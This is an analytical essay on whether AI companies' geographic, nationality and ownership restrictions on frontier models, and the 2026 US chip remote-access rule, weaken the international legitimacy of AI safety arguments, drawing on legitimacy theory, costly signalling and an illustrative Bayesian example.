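# Does Geofencing Frontier AI Undermine the International Legitimacy of Safety Arguments?

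## Who is shut out of frontier AI models, and how

Companies and governments keep much of the world's population away from the most capable AI models. They restrict access by location, nationality or who owns the firm seeking it, often citing safety or security. Does this make people and governments abroad less willing to believe that advanced AI is dangerous and needs limits? If so, does the loss of trust make it harder for countries to cooperate on the danger? The answers depend largely on whom the restrictions keep out, who imposes them and on what grounds.

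A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The three companies whose rules matter most here are all American. They are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Users reach these models over the internet, through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to the model and receive its answers. Under this arrangement, called hosted access, the company handles every request, so it can refuse one or close the account behind it at any time.

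The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or "weights", so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer cannot later withdraw access. Geofencing, which means refusing a service to users because of their location, therefore works only on hosted models. Here, the word also covers refusals based on nationality or on who owns a company.

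A company that geofences may be following its own policy, which it can change quickly. An export control is a law that requires a government licence to give a technology to foreign persons or countries. The United States applies export controls to advanced chips, and China has drafted its own controls.

### Country lists and how companies enforce them

AI companies most often exclude people by limiting access to a list of supported countries. OpenAI lists only the countries where it supports its API, so anyone who wants to know which countries are unsupported has to work out which ones are missing.

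Enforcement starts with the IP address, which identifies an internet connection and shows roughly where it is. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* tells travellers that they may have trouble logging in from an unsupported country, even with an account they opened at home. Some still see the error after they return and have to clear their browser's cache and cookies. OpenAI also blocks anyone who pays with a card or account from outside its supported countries. Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location* says users must be physically in a supported place and log in with a phone number from one.

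A VPN (virtual private network) gets around location checks by routing a user's traffic through another country. A borrowed foreign phone number and a foreign bank card get around phone and payment checks. Identity checks are harder to evade, and in 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents.

The companies explain their lists only in general terms. Anthropic has cited legal, regulatory and security risks. Google has said that it expands Gemini in line with local regulations and its own AI principles. US sanctions restrict most trade with Iran, North Korea and Cuba, which explains much of why those countries are excluded. Legal restrictions play a much smaller part in China's exclusion, for which the companies' reasons have more to do with rivalry and misuse.

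### Ownership and passports

A Chinese company can get around a country list through a subsidiary in Singapore, which has a local address, phone number and bank. Anthropic closed that route on 4 September 2025. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation that is controlled, through ownership, from a place where Anthropic does not offer its products, wherever the organisation operates. That includes entities "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". Because majority ownership is only one way to meet the control test, the wording also lets Anthropic refuse a firm in which such companies hold a smaller stake. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, no major US AI company had made such a change before.

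Anthropic argues that companies controlled by authoritarian states face laws that can compel them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees would prefer. It says these companies' subsidiaries could use Claude to build applications that end up serving a rival's military. They could also advance their own models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and then "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies. Anthropic does not rank the military and commercial concerns. It ends by linking the rule to "the safety and security of AI development", which makes the announcement a useful case for examining whether geofencing undermines the international legitimacy of safety arguments.

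Nationality is murkier. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) sets out the three groups that Anthropic's rules exclude:

- anyone who is in a country missing from Anthropic's list
- firms registered in such a country, together with their staff, wherever the staff happen to work
- firms that owners from such a country control, whether directly or through other companies

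Nationality may also shut out people who belong to none of these groups, such as a Russian citizen who lives in Lisbon and works for a Portuguese firm. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports that in October 2026 people complained on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had closed their accounts after they proved their identity with Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic says it verifies identity for security and compliance, and it had not confirmed that nationality caused the closures. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), some Chinese passport holders describe closures after verification, while others could still use Claude.

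These individual complaints do not establish that Anthropic excludes people by nationality. Anthropic may instead be treating a Russian passport as a sign that its holder is in Russia and using a VPN, though the distinction probably matters little to the subscriber in New Zealand.

### Lists of approved partners

In early April 2026 Anthropic restricted a model in a different way, giving its new Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for defensive work, under the name Project Glasswing. Internal tests suggested that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and the company judged an open release too risky. The partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

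Unlike a country list, which admits anyone living in a permitted place, Glasswing admitted only those Anthropic chose, so it kept out almost all Americans along with almost everyone else. The restriction was based on what the model could do and would have applied whatever government the user lived under.

The choice of partners still has consequences across borders. In Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma*, Tuhu Nugraha of the Indonesia Applied Economy & Regulatory Network argues that the chosen organisations gain time to test the model and prepare their systems, while finance, energy and telecommunications in most poorer countries must prepare "from the outside, with less information and less time". He adds that these countries have little say in what counts as harm or where the thresholds lie. His argument concerns who gets early warning, and it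 offers no evidence of damage yet, since he does not name a bank or ministry that asked for access and failed to get it. But his essay shows that a restriction can look from Jakarta as if it separates countries, even when it does not list any.

### When the obstacle is at the user's end

Some people lack access to a model because their own authorities block it, deliberately or not. Regulation, for example, can delay a launch. Google opened Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, in the United States and Britain in March 2023, but in the European Union only in July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had raised privacy concerns. In such cases, the company's stated reason is a legal duty to the user's own government, and the exclusion ends when the company and the authorities reach a settlement.

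Other governments block the service outright. *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* (2024) tested for interference with DNS, the system that turns a site's name into the numerical address a browser needs. A censor can make a site unreachable by returning a false address. China did this to ChatGPT. It also blocked Poe.com and a model-comparison site run by the research group LMSYS, both of which gave indirect access to ChatGPT. The study found no such block on Claude or Google's chatbot. It offers two explanations for the treatment of ChatGPT: OpenAI's lead is awkward for China's AI ambitions, and Beijing accuses the chatbot of spreading political propaganda.

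The result for Google is surprising because China has blocked most of Google's other services for years. A test of DNS alone can miss other methods of blocking. An unblocked address also does not mean that the Chinese government would welcome the service. Anthropic, for example, was not offering Claude in China, so the authorities had little to block.

Users in Russia face both kinds of obstacle. The American companies refuse to serve them, and the Russian government has been blocking the circumvention tools they could use to get around that refusal, as Human Rights Watch (2026) reported in March.

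### How many people the lists leave out

All three companies omit mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba and Belarus. About 1.74 billion people, more than a fifth of the world's population, live in these places, according to United Nations estimates for mid-2023.

Beyond this common core, the lists differ. OpenAI also leaves out Venezuela and Kosovo, and it supports Ukraine "with certain exceptions". Its list for the app, *ChatGPT Supported Countries*, has the same main gaps as its API list. Google's list for the Gemini API includes Venezuela and Kosovo but leaves out Afghanistan and Myanmar. Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* leaves out all four of these and eleven more countries: Ethiopia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia, Eritrea, Yemen, Libya, Mali, the Central African Republic and Nicaragua. Those eleven have about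 400 million inhabitants.

| List | People left out | Share of world population | People left out, without mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, API, June 2026 | 1.77 billion | 22% | 0.34 billion |
| Google, Gemini API, June 2026 | 1.83 billion | 23% | 0.41 billion |
| Anthropic, Claude, April 2026 | 2.26 billion | 28% | 0.84 billion |

These figures are rough because they count all residents, including infants and people with no internet connection. The number who would use the service if they could is much smaller. Google's figure probably overstates the exclusion, because the company directs developers outside the listed countries to Vertex AI, its cloud platform. Anthropic's list may have changed a little since April, though Meduza compared the May and November versions of its supported-regions page and found them identical.

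American law alone cannot explain Anthropic's longer list, because all three companies are subject to it and the other two serve Ethiopia and the Congo. Most of the eleven extra countries are at war or under sanctions or embargo, so caution about legal exposure is a plausible guess, but Anthropic gives no reason for any individual country. Its September 2025 ownership rule extends the exclusion beyond those countries' borders. Anthropic justified the rule by the behaviour of authoritarian rivals, with China as the example, but the rule covers every unsupported region. Read literally, it also bars the Kenyan subsidiary of an Ethiopian bank.

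Four in five of the people living in places missing from OpenAI's list are in mainland China, where the government blocks ChatGPT anyway. Even if OpenAI supported China, they would still have no lawful and simple way to use it. Excluding them reduces the number of people shut out by OpenAI from 1.77 billion to about 344 million. Excluding North Korea as well, where the government lets hardly anyone onto the open internet, reduces it to about 318 million. Russia and Iran account for nearly three quarters of those who remain.

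Whether to subtract China from Claude's count too is a judgement call. In the 2024 measurements, China was not blocking Claude, which would leave Anthropic's count at 2.26 billion. If we assume, more realistically, that Beijing would treat a popular American chatbot as it treats ChatGPT, the count is about 840 million. One can therefore argue that American companies exclude a quarter of the world or only a twentieth of it, depending mostly on whether one blames the companies or Beijing for China's exclusion.

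### What VPNs change

VPN use lowers the numbers further, by an amount that is hard to estimate. If one in ten of the 318 million people shut out of OpenAI's models got through, the total would fall to about 290 million. If one in four did, it would fall to about 240 million. For Claude, if the count includes mainland China, each tenth of the excluded population that gets access lowers the total by over 200 million.

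There is good evidence that determined users got past the geographical restrictions in the early years. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) looked for traces of ChatGPT in the abstracts of scientific preprints, using a classifier checked against papers with and without declared AI use. It found that scientists used ChatGPT more in countries where OpenAI prohibits it, whereas effective restrictions should have made use lower there. Scientists are a poor guide to whole populations, because they have strong reasons to polish their English and are better able than most people to find a workaround.

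According to CNews' *До 90% аккаунтов из России потеряли доступ к ИИ Claude* (2026), up to 90 per cent of Claude accounts belonging to people in Russia had lost access by 1 December 2026. Claude was never officially available there, so these users had already found a way around the country list. Charter'97's version of the story, *Nearly 90% Of Russians Have No Access To Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reported that fewer than 5 per cent of those who sent Anthropic their documents passed the check.

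Both figures deserve some caution. They come from MWS AI, a Russian AI company that sells its own products, which drew on industry contacts, social media posts and a survey of paying subscribers. The two outlets also disagree on what the 90 per cent refers to. CNews writes of accounts that lost access, while Charter'97 writes of users who "may have encountered restrictions", some of whom only had to verify themselves. The Charter'97 headline is wrong, since the estimate concerns existing users of one product and not Russians in general. These users can still turn to other AI models. CNews reports growing interest in Chinese models and says that more than half of companies plan to use open models more by spring 2027.

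Even heavily discounted for all this, the episode suggests that any allowance for VPNs should be smaller now than in 2023, at least for Claude, because a VPN can change a user's IP address but can't get them past a passport check.

### Withholding models and withholding chips

Public debate often conflates withholding a model with withholding the chips that models run on. Withholding a model stops people from using something another company has built, while withholding chips limits what they can build or run themselves, including open-weight models they have already downloaded.

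A US chip rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts companies' access to computing power according to where they are headquartered, even when the chips are in another country. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips had been able to rent them over the internet from data centres abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security now requires a licence to send such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the details in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

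"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, a small cluster by the standards of frontier training. The rule adds up linked data centres, so operators cannot avoid it by spreading the work over several sites. Operators that already provide this much computing to the companies concerned have 90 days to obtain a licence.

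The chip rule, like Anthropic's ownership rule, depends on where the customer's parent company is based, not just where the customer is. Otherwise, it affects quite different people. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. The stated reason is the risk that chips will be passed on to China. About 600 million people live in those five countries, all of which are on the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lists. People in Malaysia can therefore use ChatGPT or Claude, but a Malaysian firm that wants to build a data centre there now needs a US licence for the chips.

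The stated purpose differs too. The US government says in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants to stop companies from using third countries to get around existing restrictions, and to protect US national security while promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology. It does not say that advanced AI is dangerous no matter who has it. A safety argument here means a claim that advanced AI carries risks serious enough to justify some limit on building or using it. Anthropic made such an argument for Project Glasswing, while the chip rule rests on the narrower claim that a rival should not have the technology.

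The same rule also removed the export classification for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration had already said in May 2025 that it would not enforce that classification. The government can still intervene in hosted models, as the June 2026 directive on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed, but the companies ordinarily decide who may open an account.

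## Legitimacy, trust and the argument in five steps

Three American companies decide who may open an account, and the American government decides which foreign firms need a licence for chips. Nobody in Addis Ababa or Kuala Lumpur had a vote on either decision. People could call these decisions illegitimate for several reasons, but only some of those reasons affect whether people abroad believe that AI is dangerous, or whether their governments cooperate on the danger.

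### What legitimacy means

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish normative from sociological legitimacy. An institution has normative legitimacy if it really has the right to make rules and penalize those who break them, and sociological legitimacy if people widely believe it has that right. Whether geofencing weakens safety arguments abroad is mainly a sociological question, because audiences act on what they believe. The normative question still matters, since people who complain of unfair treatment may be right.

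Most later research on organisations bases its definition of legitimacy on *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995). Mark Suchman, a sociologist, defined it as a general perception that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms and beliefs of some society. He later advised dropping "desirable" because it blurs legitimacy with status and reputation. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote, refers only to perceived appropriateness. The change matters for AI. Russians who used a VPN and a borrowed phone number to reach Claude evidently found it desirable, but that isn't evidence that they thought Anthropic's rules on who may use it were proper.

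Deephouse and colleagues also sort organisations by how an audience regards them. An organisation is "accepted" if nobody has recently questioned it, "proper" if someone has evaluated and approved it, and otherwise "debated" or "illegitimate". A country list that hardly anyone reads is probably closer to accepted than to proper, and a wave of closed accounts can quickly make it debated. Drawing on older work, the chapter describes two forms this debate can take. In a performance challenge, critics say that an organisation is failing at its own task, for example that the restriction makes nobody safer. In a value challenge, they dispute the task itself, for example by saying that an American company has no business deciding this for Indonesians. Better evidence can answer a performance challenge but does little against a value challenge.

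Scholars disagree about whether support that people give for their own benefit counts as legitimacy. Suchman says it does and calls it pragmatic legitimacy. His other two kinds are moral legitimacy, based on moral approval, and cognitive legitimacy, where people take an arrangement for granted. In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), Ian Hurd says a state might follow a rule because it fears punishment, expects to gain, or believes it ought to obey. He counts only that belief as legitimacy, and it may come from the rule's content or from the procedure or body that produced the rule.

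Suppose the United States guaranteed Indonesia the use of frontier models in return for Indonesian support for limits on training them. This would be an access bargain, in which states accept limits or inspections in return for assured use of a technology. Suchman could call Indonesia's support pragmatic legitimacy. Hurd would call it self-interest, and it would last about as long as the access did. Hurd's narrower use of "legitimacy" is more helpful here because it helps predict what happens when the benefits stop.

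Hurd describes how compliance differs by motive. Where rulers rely on coercion, they spend heavily on enforcement and surveillance, people disobey when nobody is looking, and each use of force makes willing compliance less likely later. Self-interested actors keep recalculating and leave when they find a better option. People who think a rule is legitimate comply out of habit, and breaking it takes effort.

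Geofencing so far looks most like coercion. Companies rely on checks to enforce it, and many users, including scientists, evaded those checks while they were weak. However, Hurd warns that compliance alone does not reveal a motive. Evasion does not reveal one either, since a doctoral student may consider a rule legitimate and still break it to meet her thesis deadline.

In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998) distinguishes two ways to justify a decision to the people it binds. A decision has input legitimacy when it expresses their preferences and output legitimacy when it serves their common interest. Both assume that the people who make the decision are the same people who live with it. Economic interdependence breaks that assumption. Scharpf's example is the German central bank, whose interest rates had democratic backing in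 Germany but could put people out of work in France, where nobody had approved them.

The chip rule of November 2026 has the same defect. American voters can eventually remove the officials responsible for it, but a Malaysian data centre company cannot. Buchanan and Keohane argue that democratic governments ordinarily answer to their own people, and that foreigners with a legitimate interest at stake have no comparable way to hold them accountable.

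That leaves output legitimacy, for which safety is an unusual justification. If advanced AI could cause a catastrophe that crosses borders, a limit imposed in Washington or San Francisco also protects people in Malaysia, even though nobody asked them. A foreign rule can therefore earn output legitimacy abroad if people there believe the safety argument. If they don't, they see a rule they had no part in making and that does nothing for them.

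Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. Applying it to a company takes some care, since Anthropic could reply that it claims no right to rule anyone and merely declines to sell. The standard is useful for judging safety arguments because a safety argument is usually an argument for rules that other people should follow too. Under the standard, an institution should not persist in serious injustices such as violations of basic human rights, and it should provide benefits that people could not otherwise get. It should also have integrity, meaning that its conduct should not diverge grossly from its professed goals. Buchanan and Keohane fault the IMF of the 1990s on integrity because it relaxed its lending conditions for countries with powerful patrons.

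They also expect institutions to give public reasons for controversial policies and to let outsiders contest them. Anthropic's 2025 ownership rule meets that test better than its country list, because critics can dispute the published argument for the rule, while the list comes with no stated reasons.

Legitimacy is deliberately a lower standard than justice. People disagree too much about what justice requires, and insisting on justice would rule out institutions that could make the world more just. So unequal access to AI models, even if unjust, would not by itself make an international safety regime illegitimate.

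### Credibility, trust and truth

Thomas (2013) argues that much of the confusion in legal debates about legitimacy arises because writers don't distinguish what is supposed to be legitimate, in whose eyes, and on what basis. The same confusion could arise here, because a critic of "American AI policy" may be rejecting Anthropic's refusal to sell, the company as a whole, the US government, or a future treaty on large training runs. Someone could consistently reject Anthropic's refusal to sell and still welcome the treaty.

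Credibility is a property of statements. A stated reason is credible to the extent that its audience believes it is both true and the speaker's real reason. People can believe a reason is true but doubt that it is the real one. For example, a bank manager in Nairobi might accept that a new model is good at breaking into software but still suspect that its developer is holding it back to raise the price.

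Legitimacy, by contrast, gives what Buchanan and Keohane call content-independent reasons to comply. A club member who has agreed to the club's rules has a reason to follow them even if he thinks a particular rule is silly. A government that supports a cap on training runs because it finds the evidence convincing is responding to the argument, but if it accepts next year's revised cap without reopening the whole question, it is responding to legitimacy. International regimes need a good deal of this second kind of acceptance, since no country can reargue every technical threshold.

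Trust is broader than credibility. Cook, Hardin and Levi, in *Cooperation Without Trust?*, hold that one party trusts another when it believes that the other has an incentive to act in its interest or takes its interests to heart. Woodruff (2008), in a *Book review* of their work, wonders whether incentives can make one party take another's interests to heart. But even if trust depends only on incentives, geofencing can weaken it. Paying customers give a company a reason to look after them. When the company turns them away, it loses that reason, so the people it excludes have grounds to trust it less even if its motives are good.

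People who distrust a country don't necessarily distrust everything said there. Someone in Mexico who distrusts the US government on trade can still board up their windows when the US National Hurricane Center forecasts a storm.

None of this affects whether a warning is true, but people have to judge it somehow. Sperber et al. (2010) argue that the main problem with what others tell us is their interests and honesty, and much less their competence. Experiments cited in *Institutions of epistemic vigilance*, a study of the newspaper press, show that people are sensitive to whether a source has a reason to lie. The source matters less when they can assess the argument for themselves. In a talk summarized in PERITIA's *Watch Dan Sperber on Trust versus Argument*, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber says that an audience may accept a sound argument from someone it distrusts, but that audiences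 often cannot assess the arguments experts make.

Some safety arguments are easier to check than others. If Anthropic reports a flaw in a piece of software, the programmers who maintain it can check the code. But nobody can directly check a prediction that models two generations from now will escape human control. So suspicion about motives should damage the speculative warnings most, and the most ambitious proposals for international limits depend on those warnings.

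### Three hard cases

If Anthropic was right about the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, but an energy ministry outside Project Glasswing dismissed the announcement as a sales trick, the ministry's grid would be just as exposed as if it had believed the warning. This would be a failure of credibility much more than of legitimacy, because nobody has asked the ministry to obey anything. The restriction makes the failure harder to repair, since the ministry cannot test the model itself. It has to wait for evidence that does not rest on Anthropic's word, such as a confirmed flaw in its own software or a comparable model from another developer.

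A fair rule is harder to judge when its sponsor gives a false reason for it. Suppose a treaty caps everyone's largest training runs and requires the same inspections in California as in Shenzhen. Its sponsor says it fears engineered pathogens, but a leaked memo later shows that the sponsor wanted to protect its own companies' lead. The terms are still equal, and the cap may still prevent an accident.

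*Legitimacy in the Literature* (Stephens, 2025) distinguishes writers who locate legitimacy in an audience's perception that an action fits its norms from those who locate it in whether the action does fit them. On the first view, the leak could ruin the treaty overnight. On the second, it changes little, at least for an audience that cares about equal treatment and not about the sponsor's sincerity. Buchanan and Keohane take a middle position. On their criteria, the false reason counts against the regime's integrity, but failing one criterion weakens the claim to legitimacy without necessarily destroying it. That seems the most sensible answer. A government could keep the treaty, stop believing its sponsor, and be very suspicious of the next proposed amendment.

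In the third case, a government doubts what Americans tell it about AI risk but polices chip shipments through its ports because it fears losing its own supply. Hurd might class this as coercion or as self-interest, depending on whether the threat leaves the government worse off than before, but it isn't legitimacy in either case. The government cooperates fully on paper, but someone has to keep watching its ports, and it may stop cooperating once another country can supply the chips. A count of signatures or participating states therefore cannot show whether exclusion has damaged legitimacy, because states that have stopped believing the safety arguments may keep complying for years.

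### The five premises

The claim that geofencing undermines safety arguments, and cooperation with them, can now be broken into five premises:

1. The exclusion is large, and people abroad notice it.
2. They read it as self-interest.
3. That reading lowers their trust in safety arguments.
4. Lower trust reduces cooperation on AI risk.
5. Nothing gained by exclusion makes up for the loss.

Even if each premise is more likely than not, the whole argument can be unlikely to hold. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33 per cent. At 70 per cent each, it would be about 17 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative. Every premise is also a matter of degree. A slight loss of trust that slightly reduces cooperation would technically confirm premises 3 and 4, but the effect might be too small to matter.

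The size of the exclusion is the easiest part to establish, since even the lowest count is hundreds of millions of people. It is harder to establish that people abroad notice the exclusion. If premise 1 is true, they should be able to describe the restrictions when asked, and their newspapers and parliaments should discuss the subject without prompting from a researcher.

The best objection is that most people the lists exclude have little reason to notice. The largest group is in China, where the government blocks ChatGPT whatever OpenAI does, and someone who never tried to open an account may have no view on the terms. But people can object without being excluded themselves. Tuhu Nugraha, for example, criticised Project Glasswing from Indonesia, which all three companies serve.

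If premise 2, which concerns motives, is true, foreign officials and survey respondents asked to explain a restriction in their own words should mention profit or American power more often than danger. They should also mention these motives more often for restrictions that hurt a rival than for those that apply to everyone. How much a restriction should change a listener's mind depends on whether an honest speaker would also have imposed it.

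One reply is that there is often no hidden motive to detect, because the stated reasons for the chip rule and Anthropic's ownership rule already include American interests. A listener who hears "we are keeping this from our rivals" learns nothing new by concluding that the speaker is self-interested, and may not connect the rule with AI safety at all. Hurd also cautions against assuming that someone acted from self-interest just because it is hard to prove that they acted on principle.

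### From distrust of a company to doubt about the danger

A Russian subscriber who loses his Claude account may well think less of Anthropic, but Premise 3 requires that he also become less convinced that advanced AI is dangerous or that it should be limited.

An experiment would provide the cleanest evidence. Researchers could tell a random half of their respondents how American companies exclude people, then ask everyone how dangerous advanced AI is and whether their government should support limits on it. If premise 3 is true, the informed half should be less worried about AI or less willing to accept limits. A fall in the popularity of Anthropic or the United States would not be enough to confirm the premise.

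The main objection is that the warning has many sources. People get it from scientists in their own country, from novelists and from their own experience with chatbots, so they can go on believing it after they stop trusting one American company. Distrust might even increase the worry, because anyone who thinks these companies are ruthless has an extra reason to fear what they are building.

Distrust is therefore most likely to spread where the companies that exclude people are also the main source of safety warnings and nobody local can check those warnings. It is less likely to spread in a country with its own AI researchers.

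People can also accept the danger described in a safety argument but reject the limit it is used to justify as illegitimate. An official in Brasília could fully accept the danger and conclude that it is exactly why Washington should not decide who gets the technology. Surveys that measure only whether people are worried about AI will miss this reaction, which may be the more common one among governments.

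### Cooperation without trust

Under premise 4, governments that have lost trust will stay out of talks, inspections or incident reporting that they would otherwise have joined. Their absence alone would prove little, since they may have other quarrels with the United States. The evidence would be better if a government named exclusion as its reason and came back when the restriction ended, or if only the excluded countries in a group of similar ones refused. Even stated reasons deserve some doubt, because Hurd notes that leaders shade their accounts to look like good international citizens or hard-headed bargainers.

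The strongest objection is that states can cooperate without trust when each fears the same accident. Cook and colleagues argue that even a whole society can function well without much trust, because institutions and informal arrangements can take its place. Institutions between states are weaker, but states have strong reasons to avoid a disaster that would hurt them all.

Some international relations theorists disagree. The political scientist Andrew Kydd, cited in an essay on the international relations website E-IR, holds that cooperation requires some form of trust. He defines trust between states as the belief that the other side is "willing to reciprocate cooperation".

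Who is right probably depends on what the states are trying to agree on. A hotline for reporting an AI system that has got out of control takes little to run, and neither side gains much by hiding the problem while the system spreads. Fear of the accident may be enough to sustain it. A joint pause in training is different, because each side could gain by continuing in secret while the other stopped. Fear of an accident does not remove that temptation, so each government needs inspections or some confidence in the other's word. But trust in Kydd's sense concerns whether a rival will keep a promise. A government can think Americans insincere about AI safety and still expect them to honour an agreement that serves their own interests.

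The objection assumes that governments believe the accident could happen, since they would not fear it otherwise. If exclusion had persuaded Beijing or Brasília that the danger was an American invention, no shared fear would remain to hold an agreement together. Premise 3 is therefore more important than it first appears, because cooperation without trust in the speaker still requires belief in the danger. The two obvious places to look for such cooperation are the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which was unequal from the start, and the 2026 channel between the United States and China.

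### What exclusion might gain

Exclusion could be worthwhile even if it reduces cooperation, so the argument needs premise 5, which is that the benefits do not justify the loss. Supporting this premise requires showing either that the restrictions stopped few attackers, did little to slow rivals and won no concessions, or that the loss of cooperation outweighed whatever they achieved. Much of this is hard to observe, since a prevented attack leaves no trace.

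Defenders of restriction have a good reply besides preventing misuse. A company that turns away paying customers gives people some reason to think it believes its own warnings, and a government that controls access can offer it in exchange for inspections. Exclusion could therefore increase cooperation overall, even while annoying many of the people it shut out.

Exclusion should also be compared with options other than open access. Buchanan and Keohane's test of benefit depends on whether a feasible alternative would do significantly better. For example, letting a hospital in Addis Ababa use Claude after an identity check might keep most of the protection and lose less goodwill. If so, the present lists could be better than open access and still be hard to justify.

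### Publics, scientists and governments

So far "people abroad" has covered several audiences that may react differently. Hurd treats each state as a single actor that can feel obliged to follow a legitimate rule. He concedes that this simplification is contentious, and for AI it obscures too many of the differences between audiences.

People can rarely check a technical claim, so they probably give heavy weight to the speaker's apparent motives. They also learn about distant institutions partly from their own leaders. Dellmuth and Tallberg's *Legitimacy Politics* describes elites as divided over international organisations, which governments endorse but also criticise for unpopular policies. Public anger about geofencing may therefore reflect how politicians and newspapers presented it more than anything people noticed themselves.

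Scientists are in a better position to judge a warning on its merits, and distrust of a company should sway them less. But exclusion denies them the models they would need to test the company's claims. A researcher may be able to get around a country block with a VPN, but that won't work if access is limited to approved partners.

Governments have their own advisers and intelligence services, so they can judge a danger separately from the company warning of it more easily than a newspaper reader can. They also have more reason to say things they do not believe. A foreign minister may denounce American exclusion in a speech at the United Nations and send officials to a technical meeting with Americans the following week. Because he is speaking partly to an audience at home, the speech is weak evidence of his government's view of AI risk.

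The effect of public distrust also depends on how much influence people have over their government. Buchanan and Keohane argue that multilateral institutions thrive only if democratic publics see them as legitimate, because voters can punish governments for supporting institutions they reject. Most of the people the lists exclude live in China, Russia and Iran, where voters have little such power, so those with the most direct grievance have little influence over whether their governments cooperate. Public opinion can change policy more easily in Indonesia or Brazil, but people there can open a ChatGPT or Claude account, so their distrust would have to come from hearing about others' exclusion or from restrictions on chips and early access.

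## When a restriction makes a safety argument look self-interested

People in Jakarta or São Paulo cannot directly know why an American company is holding back a model, but they can see who gets it and who doesn't, and guess the motive from that. Premise 2 is a claim about which motive they usually guess.

A company may refuse to sell its model because it fears what the model can do or because it fears its competitors, so a refusal alone is weak evidence of either motive. An outsider can better judge the motive by asking which customers the company turned away, what it lost by doing so, and whether a company with the other motive would have done the same.

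### Costly signals

A costly signal is an action that reveals something about the person who takes it, because someone with different intentions or abilities would not have found it worthwhile. The economist Michael Spence set out the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using the example of education. Employers can't directly observe which applicants will be productive. If less able people find a degree harder to finish, employers can infer ability from the degree, even if the course taught nothing useful.

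Employers learn something from the degree only because it is harder for one kind of applicant to earn than for the other. Likewise, lost revenue is evidence of a company's sincerity only to the extent that an insincere company would have kept the revenue. A company that turns away a customer it expects to become a competitor may be giving up revenue now to protect more of it later.

James Fearon, a political scientist, applied the idea to states in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). He distinguished sinking costs, where a government spends resources up front (by moving troops, for instance), from tying hands, where it arranges to be worse off later if it breaks its word. A company sinks costs when it refuses customers, and it would tie its hands if it gave outside inspectors the power to stop a release. A country list does little to tie a company's hands, since the company can rewrite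 it at any time.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much a listener should change their mind. The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Suppose a listener abroad thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or self-interested. A sincere company restricts its model because it believes the model is dangerous, while a self-interested one wants to protect its own lead or its country's.

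The company now excludes only its rivals. The listener thinks a sincere company would do this with probability 0.6 and a self-interested one with probability 0.9. The new belief in sincerity is 0.5 × 0.6, divided by the total probability of seeing this restriction from either kind of company:

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.45) = 0.40

Suppose instead that the company withholds the model from everyone, including customers in its home country. This is a drastic step, so a sincere company might take it with a probability of only 0.3, and a self-interested one with a probability of, say, 0.05. The probability that the company is sincere then rises from 0.5 to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.025), or about 0.86.

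| Starting belief that the company is sincere | After it excludes only rivals | After it withholds the model from everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.60 |

A suspicious listener, who starts out giving the company a 0.2 probability of being sincere, ends up thinking it is probably sincere if it also turns away its own customers. Excluding rivals lowers a neutral listener's estimate by only ten percentage points, because many sincere people would also keep a dangerous technology from a rival first.

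Several such restrictions would have a larger effect than one. Five would take the neutral listener from 0.5 to about 0.12 if each were independent evidence, but they are not really independent. Once people have concluded that a company's policy is aimed at China, a fifth rule aimed at China adds little evidence.

Listeners in different countries are most likely to disagree about the 0.6, which is how likely they think it is that someone who sincerely feared AI would fear it most in a particular rival's hands. A listener in Warsaw may find that obvious and put the figure at 0.85, in which case their belief that the fear is sincere barely moves, to 0.49. A listener in Beijing who finds the fear absurd might put it at 0.2, and the same rule would lower their belief to 0.18.

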